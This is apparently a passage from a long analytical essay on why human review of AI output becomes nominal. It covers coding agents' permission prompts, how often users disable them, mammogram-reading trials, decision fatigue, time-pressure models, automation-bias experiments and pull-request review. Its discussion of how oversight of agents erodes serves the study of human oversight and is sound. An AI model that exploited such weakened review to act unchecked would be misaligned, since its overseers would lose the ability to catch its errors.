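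Part of the difficulty is the prompt itself. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies this as the case in which the user gets the least information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. Unless the developer opens the file, she can't tell what the script does, and her approval is nominal however alert she is. This doesn't entirely excuse the 1,053 testers, because their command was visibly dangerous.

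#### What changes with experience

Developers also respond to repeated prompts by turning them off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

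That interpretation is plausible, and it would mean that users can approve fewer actions without exercising less oversight. But users who no longer get prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if users' attention stayed the same or fell. Interruptions also don't always catch mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the report in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

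By the summer of 2026, the prompts had lost much of their remaining effect. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). An organisation that counts only the prompts its developers answered would miss the ones they had switched off.

#### How developers explain it

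Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. People could choose more than one answer, and many described looking at only part of a request, such as the file name. About a third (34%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher, because people tend to underreport their carelessness.

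The interviewees' explanations do not all describe monotony. One clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, which fits habituation or an automatic response. Another said there was "no way" to go through all the requests, which is a complaint about time. A third read each request and called it exhausting. Several paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage, which may be sensible. They might all have the same approval rate despite their different reasons.

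In the survey, 77% of the practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If these accounts are accurate, practitioners mainly stop examining requests that look familiar, so a dangerous request that looks ordinary would get the least scrutiny.

The strongest evidence that the task matters more than the person comes from a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. They may have relied on the later code review to catch problems, but it can't catch all of them, since a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

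Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than other developers. Heavier use could explain both the awareness and the lack of review, because people who work with agents all day hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The survey collected self-reported habits at a single point in time, so it cannot show which came first, and its sample does not represent all developers.

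Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, offers a broader explanation called the normalisation of deviance. People skip a procedure, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Brandwine expects reviewers who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. This order matches the decline among Anthropic's testers, although it is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement. Hembree notes that Amazon would profit if its customers ran agents without a person approving every step.

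### Over a million mammograms

Breast screening is a test of whether repetition always wears down judgment. In England's screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. They work in batches, and both usually go through a batch in the same order. If their attention fades as they go, both are more likely to miss the cancers at the end.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*. For a year, they randomly assigned batches at 46 screening centres so that the second reader followed either the same order as the first, as a control, or the reverse order. Reversing the order meant that the scans one reader saw late in the batch were seen early by the other. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers, and a typical batch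 held the scans of about 35 women.

| | Reverse order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Disagreements between the two readers | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection rate ran from 0.02 percentage points lower to 0.04 higher. Reversing the order could therefore have helped readers find at most about four more cancers per 10,000 women, beyond the roughly 87 they found anyway. This result does not fit a steep decline across the batch.

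The trial tested a remedy, so its result is only indirect evidence about attention. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same readings, examined attention more directly by tracking readers' accuracy through a batch. It did not find a vigilance decrement. Readers became faster and more accurate overall as they went on, raising fewer false alarms with no significant change in the share of cancers they detected.

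Readers more likely speed up and recall fewer women because they settle into a batch and become better at dismissing harmless features than because they lose interest. Readers who had stopped looking would also have found fewer cancers, and these readers did not.

The trial does not rule out that repetition harms performance. It compared early and late cases within batches of a few dozen, after which readers could pause, and did not compare the first hour of work with the eighth. It is also consistent with the Boston study, in which radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Rarity could make a reader miss the same share of cancers throughout a batch, and comparing early with late cases would not detect that effect.

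### Why trained readers may hold up

Rarity can't explain why breast readers kept performing well and the testers of Claude Code did not. Fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer, which is rare enough to cause problems in laboratory experiments. Skill in the subject is evidently not enough to explain the difference either. English readers must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and regularly take tests on known cases, but the testers were professionals too. Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were also careful with code but careless with prompts.

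A more promising explanation is what the reader has to do with each case. Unless an AI has already marked the mammogram, the reader must search it and form her own view before she can give a verdict. A permission prompt already contains the answer the developer expects to give, so the developer can complete the whole task by clicking. Mammograms also differ from one another, which should make habituation weaker, much as varied warnings kept people's attention longer than identical ones.

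Examining scans is also the breast reader's main job, whereas a prompt interrupts the developer's. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Careful review delays someone who wants the program finished, which gives them a reason to approve quickly.

The consequences of a mistake may also matter. A missed cancer can kill the patient, and the error may later be traced to the reader. Most careless approvals of an agent's commands have no consequences, so the developer learns to see checking as unnecessary. The testers had even less at stake, because a dangerous command could not have harmed their own projects.

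We can't rank these explanations from the evidence, because the breast trial and the prompt experiment differ in all the proposed factors. A useful experiment would have the same skilled people judge the same cases with and without a proposed answer to confirm. If forming their own verdict helps people sustain their performance, it should fall faster over a long run when they only have to confirm.

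Desk B lies somewhere between the two. The receipts look alike and arrive with a proposed total, much as prompts do. But checking them is the reviewer's whole job, and each screen shows her everything she needs to find an error. An employer who cites the breast trial as proof that she will stay accurate for 480 receipts is assuming that her work resembles a radiologist's. It resembles prompt-clicking in the respects that probably matter most, though none of the people in these studies did her job.

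AI could also make the radiologist's work more like Desk B. If software labels each mammogram normal and she only has to confirm, she has a proposed answer and a quick way to accept it. The 2016 and 2024 findings would then apply less to her work, because they come from people who read the scans themselves.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

Writers on approval prompts sometimes attribute careless clicking to decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions wears people out, so that later decisions are worse or fall back on the easiest option. Unlike monotony, decision fatigue should affect anyone who makes many decisions, even varied ones. The planning officer who examined 24 different applications in a shift would suffer from it, although her work was neither excessive nor repetitive. Changing tasks would not help her if the new task also required decisions.

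*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known evidence, analysed 1,112 rulings by judges on Israeli parole boards, whose days were divided into three sessions by two meal breaks. Judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the share returned to about 65% after a break. The study attributed the fall to mental fatigue from repeated rulings, which led judges to choose the safe option of leaving prisoners where they were.

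Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often at any time of day, usually came last before the break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern persisted when they took legal representation into account.

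Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. If a judge with six minutes left before lunch avoids starting a case that looks likely to run over, the last cases heard will mostly be quick refusals, and the approval rate will fall without any decline in the quality of judgment. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce a substantial part of the drop. They do not prove that the judges planned this way, but they mean that the drop alone cannot be used to measure fatigue.

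Support for the theory behind decision fatigue has also weakened. The theory drew on "ego depletion", the claim that self-control uses up a limited store. When 23 laboratories tested this with more than 2,000 people in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), the average effect was close to zero. A preregistered analysis of decisions by healthcare staff, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025), also failed to find decision fatigue. The theory also has difficulty explaining why the breast readers became more accurate as they made one consequential decision after another.

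This evidence makes decision fatigue a poor default explanation when a reviewer starts approving everything, though it doesn't show that people can decide all day without tiring. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses decision fatigue to explain why developers who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session switch on "YOLO mode", which approves every action without asking. But according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks already bypassed, before the user has made any decisions in the session that could have tired them. Those users remember what the prompts were like and don't want to answer them again.

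## Time pressure: too few seconds per case

Most developers who click through an agent's permission requests could read them if they chose to, but the reviewer at Desk C does not have time to check her insurance claims properly. Each claim needs two minutes and her schedule allows 24 seconds, so she will miss things even if she is alert, willing and good at her job. How much she misses depends on how quickly she can gather evidence from a claim.

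### A tally cut off by a deadline

A simple model from psychology treats a judgment as a running tally. As the reviewer reads, each detail counts for or against the AI's recommendation, and she adds it to the tally. On average the tally moves towards the right answer by v every second. Some details mislead, so it also wanders at random, by an amount that depends on the noise s. After T seconds, the tally has moved vT in the right direction on average, while the random part has grown only to about s√T, because misleading details partly cancel out. If the deadline forces her to answer at that moment, and she goes by the side of zero on which the tally stands, then

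accuracy = Φ(vT / s√T) = Φ(v√T / s),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a position on the standard normal curve into a share. It reverses the z in the formulas for sensitivity and criterion.

Suppose accuracy is 97.7%, or Φ(2), at 120 seconds per case. At 24 seconds, a fifth of the time, v√T/s falls from 2 to 0.89 and accuracy falls to about 81%.

| Time per claim | v√T/s | Accuracy |
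|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 2.83 | 99.8% |
| 120 seconds | 2.00 | 97.7% |
| 60 seconds | 1.41 | 92.1% |
| 24 seconds | 0.89 | 81.4% |
| 6 seconds | 0.45 | 67.3% |

Cutting the time from four minutes to two loses about two percentage points, which a manager might not notice. Halving it again, to one minute, loses nearly six. A company that saw little effect from one cut can therefore easily underestimate the effect of the next.

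An accuracy of 81% here means that the reviewer catches 81% of the wrong claims and rejects 19% of the right ones. Of the 1,200 claims at Desk C, she would reject about two that are wrong and 222 that are right. No insurer would tolerate that for long, and she would soon demand stronger evidence before objecting.

Time pressure does more harm when errors are rare, because a reviewer needs strong evidence to contradict an AI that is nearly always right, and strong evidence takes time to collect. If one claim in 500 is wrong and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer with two minutes per claim who follows the rule for choosing a criterion should catch 94% of the errors and reject 0.8% of the right claims. With 24 seconds, she should catch only 50% of the errors and reject 3.6% of the right claims. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, she should catch 67% of the errors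 with two minutes and about one in 200 with 24 seconds.

### When the file takes time to open

The model assumes that evidence starts to arrive in the first second. At many desks the reviewer has to open the claim, wait for a scanned invoice to load and find the right page before she learns anything. If this takes t₀ seconds, accuracy is Φ(v√(T − t₀)/s) when T is longer than t₀, and she has no evidence from the file when T is shorter.

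Suppose that opening the file takes 20 of the 120 seconds at Desk C, and that reading for the other 100 gives an accuracy of 97.7%. A limit of 24 seconds then leaves four seconds for reading, and accuracy is about 66%, compared with 81% under the simpler formula. A limit of 20 seconds leaves no time for reading. The reviewer has seen only the AI's answer, and her best policy is to approve it. She will catch no errors, so her review is nominal however attentive she is.

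Opening time also affects whether she should skim all 1,200 claims at 24 seconds each or read 240 properly and sign the rest unread. If a miss again counts as much as 100 false alarms and there is no opening time, skimming catches about 1.2 errors a shift and reading 240 claims catches about 0.45. With 20 seconds of opening time, skimming catches only about 0.13, while reading 240 still catches about 0.45. A reviewer should therefore skim every claim if everything is on one screen, but read only some of them if she has to open attachments.

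Real files also differ from the model because evidence seldom arrives steadily. A wrong total may be obvious at once, whereas an expired policy shows only on the page that gives its dates. A hurried reviewer turns first to the pages where she expects trouble, so her accuracy on the errors she expects falls more slowly than the formula implies. More time on the pages she reads does not help her find errors on the pages she skips. If v is zero, the formula gives 50% at any T, which describes a reviewer who would not recognise the error if she saw it, like the programmers who never thought of refunds.

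The model also cuts off every case after the same number of seconds. A reviewer who controls her own pace can settle an obvious claim in five seconds and spend the time she saves on a doubtful one. A countdown on each case prevents this, so it does more damage than a daily time limit that allows the same average time per case.

### Experiments with a countdown

Psychologists were testing people with automated advice under time limits well before the current generation of AI. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had participants screen X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and some had an unreliable one. Under the tally model, a screener who is right 90% of the time with 9 seconds per image should be right about 82% of the time with 4.5 seconds.

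In their first experiment, participants received the aid's advice before inspecting the image, and the shorter time limit worsened performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter limit worsened performance only for those without an aid. Late advice may make up for what a hurried search missed, while early advice takes up some of the available time and may shorten the search. In both experiments, participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

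*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) used longer tasks. Participants recruited online prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. The best choice scored 1, a correct but second-best choice 0.5 and a wrong choice 0. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It chose the best medicine in about 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, so its average score was 0.70. Participants were put under time pressure by a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each patient. The patient timer turned orange and then red, but it did not stop anyone from continuing.

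Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant accepted. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the AI's answer came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The design was flawed because people who had worked with a timer kept up much the same pace after it was removed. If reviewers do the same, a backlog could still affect their work after they have cleared it, although the sessions in this experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

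The second experiment therefore put 316 people in separate groups, each with timers throughout or without them.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per case, no timers | Seconds per case, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI's answer first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

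Without AI, participants lost a good part of their score under time pressure. When they saw the AI's answer first, time pressure hardly changed their score but led them to accept many more of its bad recommendations. The score barely reflected this change because someone who copied the AI every time would still have scored 0.70. At Desk C, where copying the AI gives the right answer 499 times in 500, the same change would have almost no effect on the overall score.

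Choosing medicines for aliens is very different from reviewing insurance claims. The AI was wrong or second-best in 40% of cases, so participants had far more reason to check than reviewers of an accurate system do. Accepting a second-best medicine also counted as overreliance, even though it was a correct choice. The direction of the change from 41% to 59% may carry over to other work, but its size probably doesn't.

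#### Pathologists with ten seconds

The closest experiment to professional review is Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Its 28 participants, who were pathologists, trainee pathologists and other pathology staff, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when the percentage is too low, below 25% in the case studied. Each participant judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

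Participants working alone were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI therefore offset most of the countdown's effect on average accuracy.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked for cases in which a participant first put an image on the correct side of the 25% line, then moved to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. They found 38 among 560 estimates, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in the 280 estimates made under a countdown and 19 in the 280 made without one. The reversed estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and a wide spread in both groups, that difference is only suggestive.

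Participants moved closer to the AI's answers under time pressure. Their average shift from their first answer towards the AI's rose from 0.49 to 0.55, where 0 means no shift and 1 means complete adoption.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same data with a statistical model to estimate how much weight participants gave their own first answer and the AI's. The AI's estimate counted nearly as much as their own, and it counted for more under the countdown. People with more professional experience relied on the AI less. This is a fuller analysis of the same 28 people, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding.

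Neither analysis can fully separate reliance on the AI from ordinary inconsistency, because the experiment had no second round without AI. Pathologists who judge the same image twice often give different estimates. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI estimates 50%, and two weeks later the pathologist estimates 40% without looking at the AI's estimate. The measure still gives a score of 0.5. Some of the reversals around the 25% line may also be ordinary inconsistency. A countdown makes estimates less consistent, which could explain part of the apparent rise in reliance.

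### When haste favours the machine

Relying more on an AI when time is short need not be a bias. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, while a person, under the tally model, is right 97.7% of the time with two minutes and 81% with 24 seconds. Her own verdict is better when she has two minutes, but she would do better to copy the aid when she has only 24 seconds.

In an experiment by Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), participants searched for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid, under more or less time pressure. Those under more pressure depended more on the aid, and their overall performance improved when it was highly reliable and suffered when it was not. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might even be used to get people to trust reliable automation enough.

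That suggestion makes sense if the aim is to get the most right answers, but it defeats the purpose of a human-in-the-loop mandate, because a reviewer who always agrees catches no errors. An employer who measures only accuracy would also have reason to keep her short of time.

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow an AI's suggestion. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) examined two time limits separately, one on forming a first answer and one on considering the AI's suggestion afterwards. People worked on spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. Less time for the first answer had different effects in the two tasks. Less time for the final decision made people less likely to follow the AI, and they generally tended to keep their first answer.

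The results fit together fairly well if people in a hurry tend to keep whichever answer is already in place. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, participants already had their own answer, and to change it they had to read and weigh the suggestion. When Swaroop and colleagues showed the AI's answer first, agreeing took the least work. In most review jobs the AI makes its recommendation before the reviewer starts, and an objection often needs written reasons, so time pressure will usually make reviewers more likely to accept the recommendation.

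None of these studies was designed to test this explanation, and it doesn't account for every result. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, overreliance also rose, from 36% to 44%, among people who had first answered on their own. They had been short of time for their first answer as well as for the revision, so they may have trusted that answer less. The wider evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites an experiment on predicting students' performance in which time limits made people adjust less from the AI's answer, and one on consumers' price judgments in which time pressure made no difference.

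Much of the advice in these experiments was also quick to take in, such as a percentage or a one-line reason, whereas a language model may give a page of argument with its recommendation. A reviewer with 24 seconds could spend them all reading that argument and have no time left to check the documents for evidence about the claim.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown in an experiment differs from time pressure at work. Pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not a time limit on each one, so they can hurry through some and spend longer on others. Their mistakes also affect patients.

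A study of American patent examiners by the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman comes closer to the real situation. The patent office allots examiners a number of hours per application, and fewer as they rise in grade. Naito cites this work to show that promoted examiners search less and grant more patents of doubtful validity. Less time may not be the only reason, because promotion may also bring more independence from supervisors, which could make examiners more willing to grant patents.

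The direction of the errors matters most for human review. Hurried examiners became more likely to grant applications, whereas the tally model predicts more mistakes of both kinds, with good applications refused as well as bad ones granted. The way examiners search probably explains the shift towards granting. An examiner refuses an application largely because she finds an earlier invention that anticipates it. American law entitles the applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason for refusal, so an unfinished search ends in a grant.

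A different formula suits this kind of work. If an examiner has the same chance of finding the decisive document in each hour of searching, her chance of having found it after T hours is

1 − e^(−λT),

where λ is the rate at which searching succeeds. Suppose the full allotment of hours gives her a 90% chance. Half the allotment gives 68%, so the share of bad applications that she misses rises from 10% to 32%. She still refuses no good application, because it has no such document to find. Reviewing an AI's recommendation is often a search of this kind, since the reviewer approves unless she finds something wrong. Time pressure then shows up only as more approvals, which is also what an improvement in the AI would look like.

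Examiners work under a documented quota of hours per application, but they judge other people's applications rather than automated decisions. They also have to justify their decisions in writing, and they have no on-screen recommendation to accept. A reviewer of automated decisions who is equally short of time can more easily save time by accepting the system's recommendation.

### A mandate to double output

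Software companies offer evidence from human review of AI output. Developers usually propose changes to a program in a pull request, which a colleague can examine before the changes become part of the code. AI tools have made writing these changes much faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

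The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
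|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a review with a person's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Careful review grew roughly in step with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Across the company, the volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and 21% of them received comments, which comes to about 1.7 times as many commented reviews as before, not far above the growth in reviewers. The rest of the new changes were approved without comment or received no human review.

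A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. Some of the missing reviews were deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Those changes had no human reviewer, so they aren't cases of a reviewer signing without looking.

Two findings suggest that the cause was a lack of time more than trust in AI. After the mandate, changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers who trusted AI would more likely have approved such changes with little scrutiny.

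IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* quotes Darren Meyer, a security researcher at the firm Checkmarx, who blames the decline in human review on pressure from markets, managers and investors to ship faster. A study by He and colleagues only partly supports this. Output barely changed after the order to raise it, but rose as individual developers adopted AI tools and used them more. Reviewers' queues therefore grew mainly because the tools made code easier to write. Still, the target counted only merged changes, so engineers got no credit toward it for reviewing a colleague's code.

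The target was therefore a quota on authors, but it also put reviewers under time pressure, even though it didn't mention them. A quota on reviewers would be easier to recognise because the employer would have written down the time per case or the number of cases per day. The study describes no such rule at this company, and anyone looking only for a rule about review speed would have found nothing wrong.

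#### Flat reverts

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly, and authors did not open more fixes after their AI-written changes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but warn that these measures miss slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

There is another reason for caution when reported errors come from review. Naito points out that if V is the number of cases, p the share that are wrong and d the chance that review detects an error, reviewers find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). If 1% of 1,000 cases are wrong and the chance of detection is 80%, reviewers find eight errors and miss two. If the volume then doubles and the chance of detection falls to 40%, they miss 12 but still find eight, so a manager who counts the errors found would see no change.

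Reverts are a better signal than this, because they happen after a change is in use and may follow an obvious failure. But someone still has to notice the fault and trace it to the change, and developers with less time to read code may also be slower to do that.

#### Open-source projects

Evidence from one company with a generous AI budget and a public target is limited, and public code offers a wider view. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects. It found that 61% had no recorded review and that agents alone reviewed many of the others. Its counts imply that a person left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests. Maintainers may have looked at more of them without leaving a record.

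*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less drastic pattern in open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, hardly a change from early 2024, before agents were in use. The review rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the figures were weighted by contributor. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a few people who submit many pull requests.

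The human review rate fell most sharply among "fleet operators", people who direct many agents at once, from about 50% of their changes in early 2024 to below 30% later. A shortage of reviewing time would produce this fall, because one person with many agents can submit far more than colleagues can read. But these contributors had a low rate before they had agents, so part of the gap reflects how they already worked. Open-source projects also rarely set working hours, and reviewers' utilisation can't be calculated without knowing how much time they had.

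## How to tell which condition is present

An employer who suspects that review has become nominal can usually check the override rate and the time per case, which the software already records. Either measure can indicate a problem, but not its cause.

### Override rates and review times

The override rate mixes the AI's performance with the reviewer's. If p is the prevalence of errors, H the share of wrong cases the reviewer catches and F the share of right cases she rejects, then

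override rate = pH + (1 − p)F.

A fall in the override rate does not show whether review has got worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors and rejects 1% of the cases the AI gets right. Her override rate is about 4%. A year later it is about 1%. The AI may now be wrong in only one case in 500, while she reviews as well as before. Or the AI may be no better, and she now catches only 15% of the errors and rejects one in 400 of the cases it gets right. Either change would produce the lower rate, but in the second case more than twice as many errors get through as before. Even an employer who knew that the reviewer had got worse could not tell from the rate whether the cause was underload, monotony or time pressure.

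Time per case is a little more informative. If a file takes 20 seconds to open and the reviewer approves it in two, she did not read it. But a two-second approval could come from any of the three desks. The night reviewer at Desk A may want to get back to her film. The reviewer at Desk B may press the key out of habit, with 58 of her 60 seconds left over. The reviewer at Desk C may sign some claims unread to make time for others.

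Average review times can hide claims that were signed unread. A reviewer at Desk C who reads 240 claims for two minutes each and signs the other 960 unread averages 24 seconds per claim, the same as a colleague who skims all 1,200 for 24 seconds each. The median would separate them, since it is close to zero for the first reviewer and 24 seconds for the second. Long review times can also mislead, because the clock keeps running when a reviewer leaves a file open to make coffee.

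Comparing the time a reviewer takes with the time she has helps show whether she is under time pressure. A reviewer who takes two seconds when she could take 60 is not short of time, whatever else is wrong. Review software seldom records the time available, so the employer has to work it out from her shift, caseload and other duties.

### Other signs in a reviewer's behaviour

Before their experiment with coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 students and working professionals who regularly used generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. The interviewees mentioned writing short prompts, skimming summaries, not reading commands, and watching YouTube while the agent worked. No single behaviour consistently indicated good or poor oversight. A long exchange could be little more than "this did not work, fix this", and a short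 prompt could come from someone who wasn't thinking or from someone who knew exactly what to ask for.

The interviewees' reasons were more informative than their behaviour. One checked less when rushing, and another stopped checking once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Some knew they were being careless at the time and thought it acceptable for unimportant work. Others noticed only afterwards, when something went wrong, and one said that being busy made it harder to notice. Asking reviewers is therefore worthwhile, but they will not report lapses they did not notice.

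The experiment with 36 programmers tested some of these signs. Participants who resolved a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured diligence by keystrokes would therefore tend to rate the less successful reviewers as more diligent. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful reviews. Eye movements seemed to, but the pattern did not hold up when the researchers compared each participant's two attempts.

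Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness didn't help compare one person with another, since some people give higher ratings than others. Comparing each person's ratings across tasks worked better. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they caught it. They gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

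### What each condition predicts

The same approach works for causes. One reviewer's results at different times and under different arrangements reveal more than any single figure about her.

| What to observe | Underload | Monotony | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection on the first cases of a shift | Good | Good for a newcomer, weaker after weeks of the same check | Already poor |
| Change over the following hours | Falls, often within half an hour | Falls as the identical checks add up | Little change at first, then worse if she tires |
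| After a rest | Recovers | Recovers, perhaps only partly | No lasting gain |
| After a change of task | Recovers | Recovers, if the new cases look different | No gain on returning to the same quota |
| With more time per case | No gain | Little gain | Clear gain |
| With fewer cases | No gain, or worse | Some gain, because the run is shorter | Clear gain, if she may use the time |
| Spare time | Plenty, much of it unused | Often some, unused | None |

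These predictions combine results from separate experiments with some inference. The underload rows assume that silence counts as approval, or that idleness has dulled the reviewer by the time a case arrives. If every case waits for her signature, her detection rate may hardly fall.

Giving reviewers extra time per case distinguishes the three conditions most clearly, since only a rushed reviewer has much use for it. The trial has to last long enough for a rushed reviewer to slow down. In the medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked with a timer kept up nearly the same pace after it was removed, and a reviewer who has worked under quotas for months may need weeks to adjust. A rest is less useful as a test, because it also relieves ordinary tiredness, which can accompany any of the conditions.

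Some failures fit none of the columns. If the only problem is that errors are rare, the reviewer may miss the same share of them from the first case to the last, and a rest will not help. A reviewer whose manager forbids overrides will also approve at a constant rate all day, but she can say which cases she thinks are wrong if someone asks her privately.

#### How many errors the test needs

Every row except the last requires known errors, and a good AI makes very few. Suppose the employer at Desk B wants to find out whether detection falls from 80% in the first hour of a shift to 60% in the last. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 80 wrong receipts from each of those hours. At one error in 500 and 60 receipts an hour, the first hour of a shift contains 0.12 wrong receipts on average, so collecting 80 would take about 670 shifts, or more than two and a half years. To find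 them, someone would also have to recheck about 40,000 receipts for each of the two hours. At Desk A, where a wrong proposal arrives about once in 42 shifts, the test would take far too long without planted errors.

Testing reviewers with planted errors can change how alert they are. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the contrast is tentative. If it holds, a reviewer who has just learned that she missed a planted error will be unusually alert for the next case or two, and closely spaced tests will overstate her usual performance.

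An employer should start with the tests that don't require any errors to examine. Utilisation, calculated from the schedule, shows whether time pressure is unavoidable. Watching the desk for an hour usually shows whether the reviewer mostly waits or mostly repeats the same check. The more demanding tests are for finding out whether the condition that is plainly present is causing the misses. An office that checks identical receipts at a utilisation of 1.5 has both monotony and time pressure, and only a trial with more time would show how many of the misses come from each.

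### Overload against desensitisation in clinical alerts

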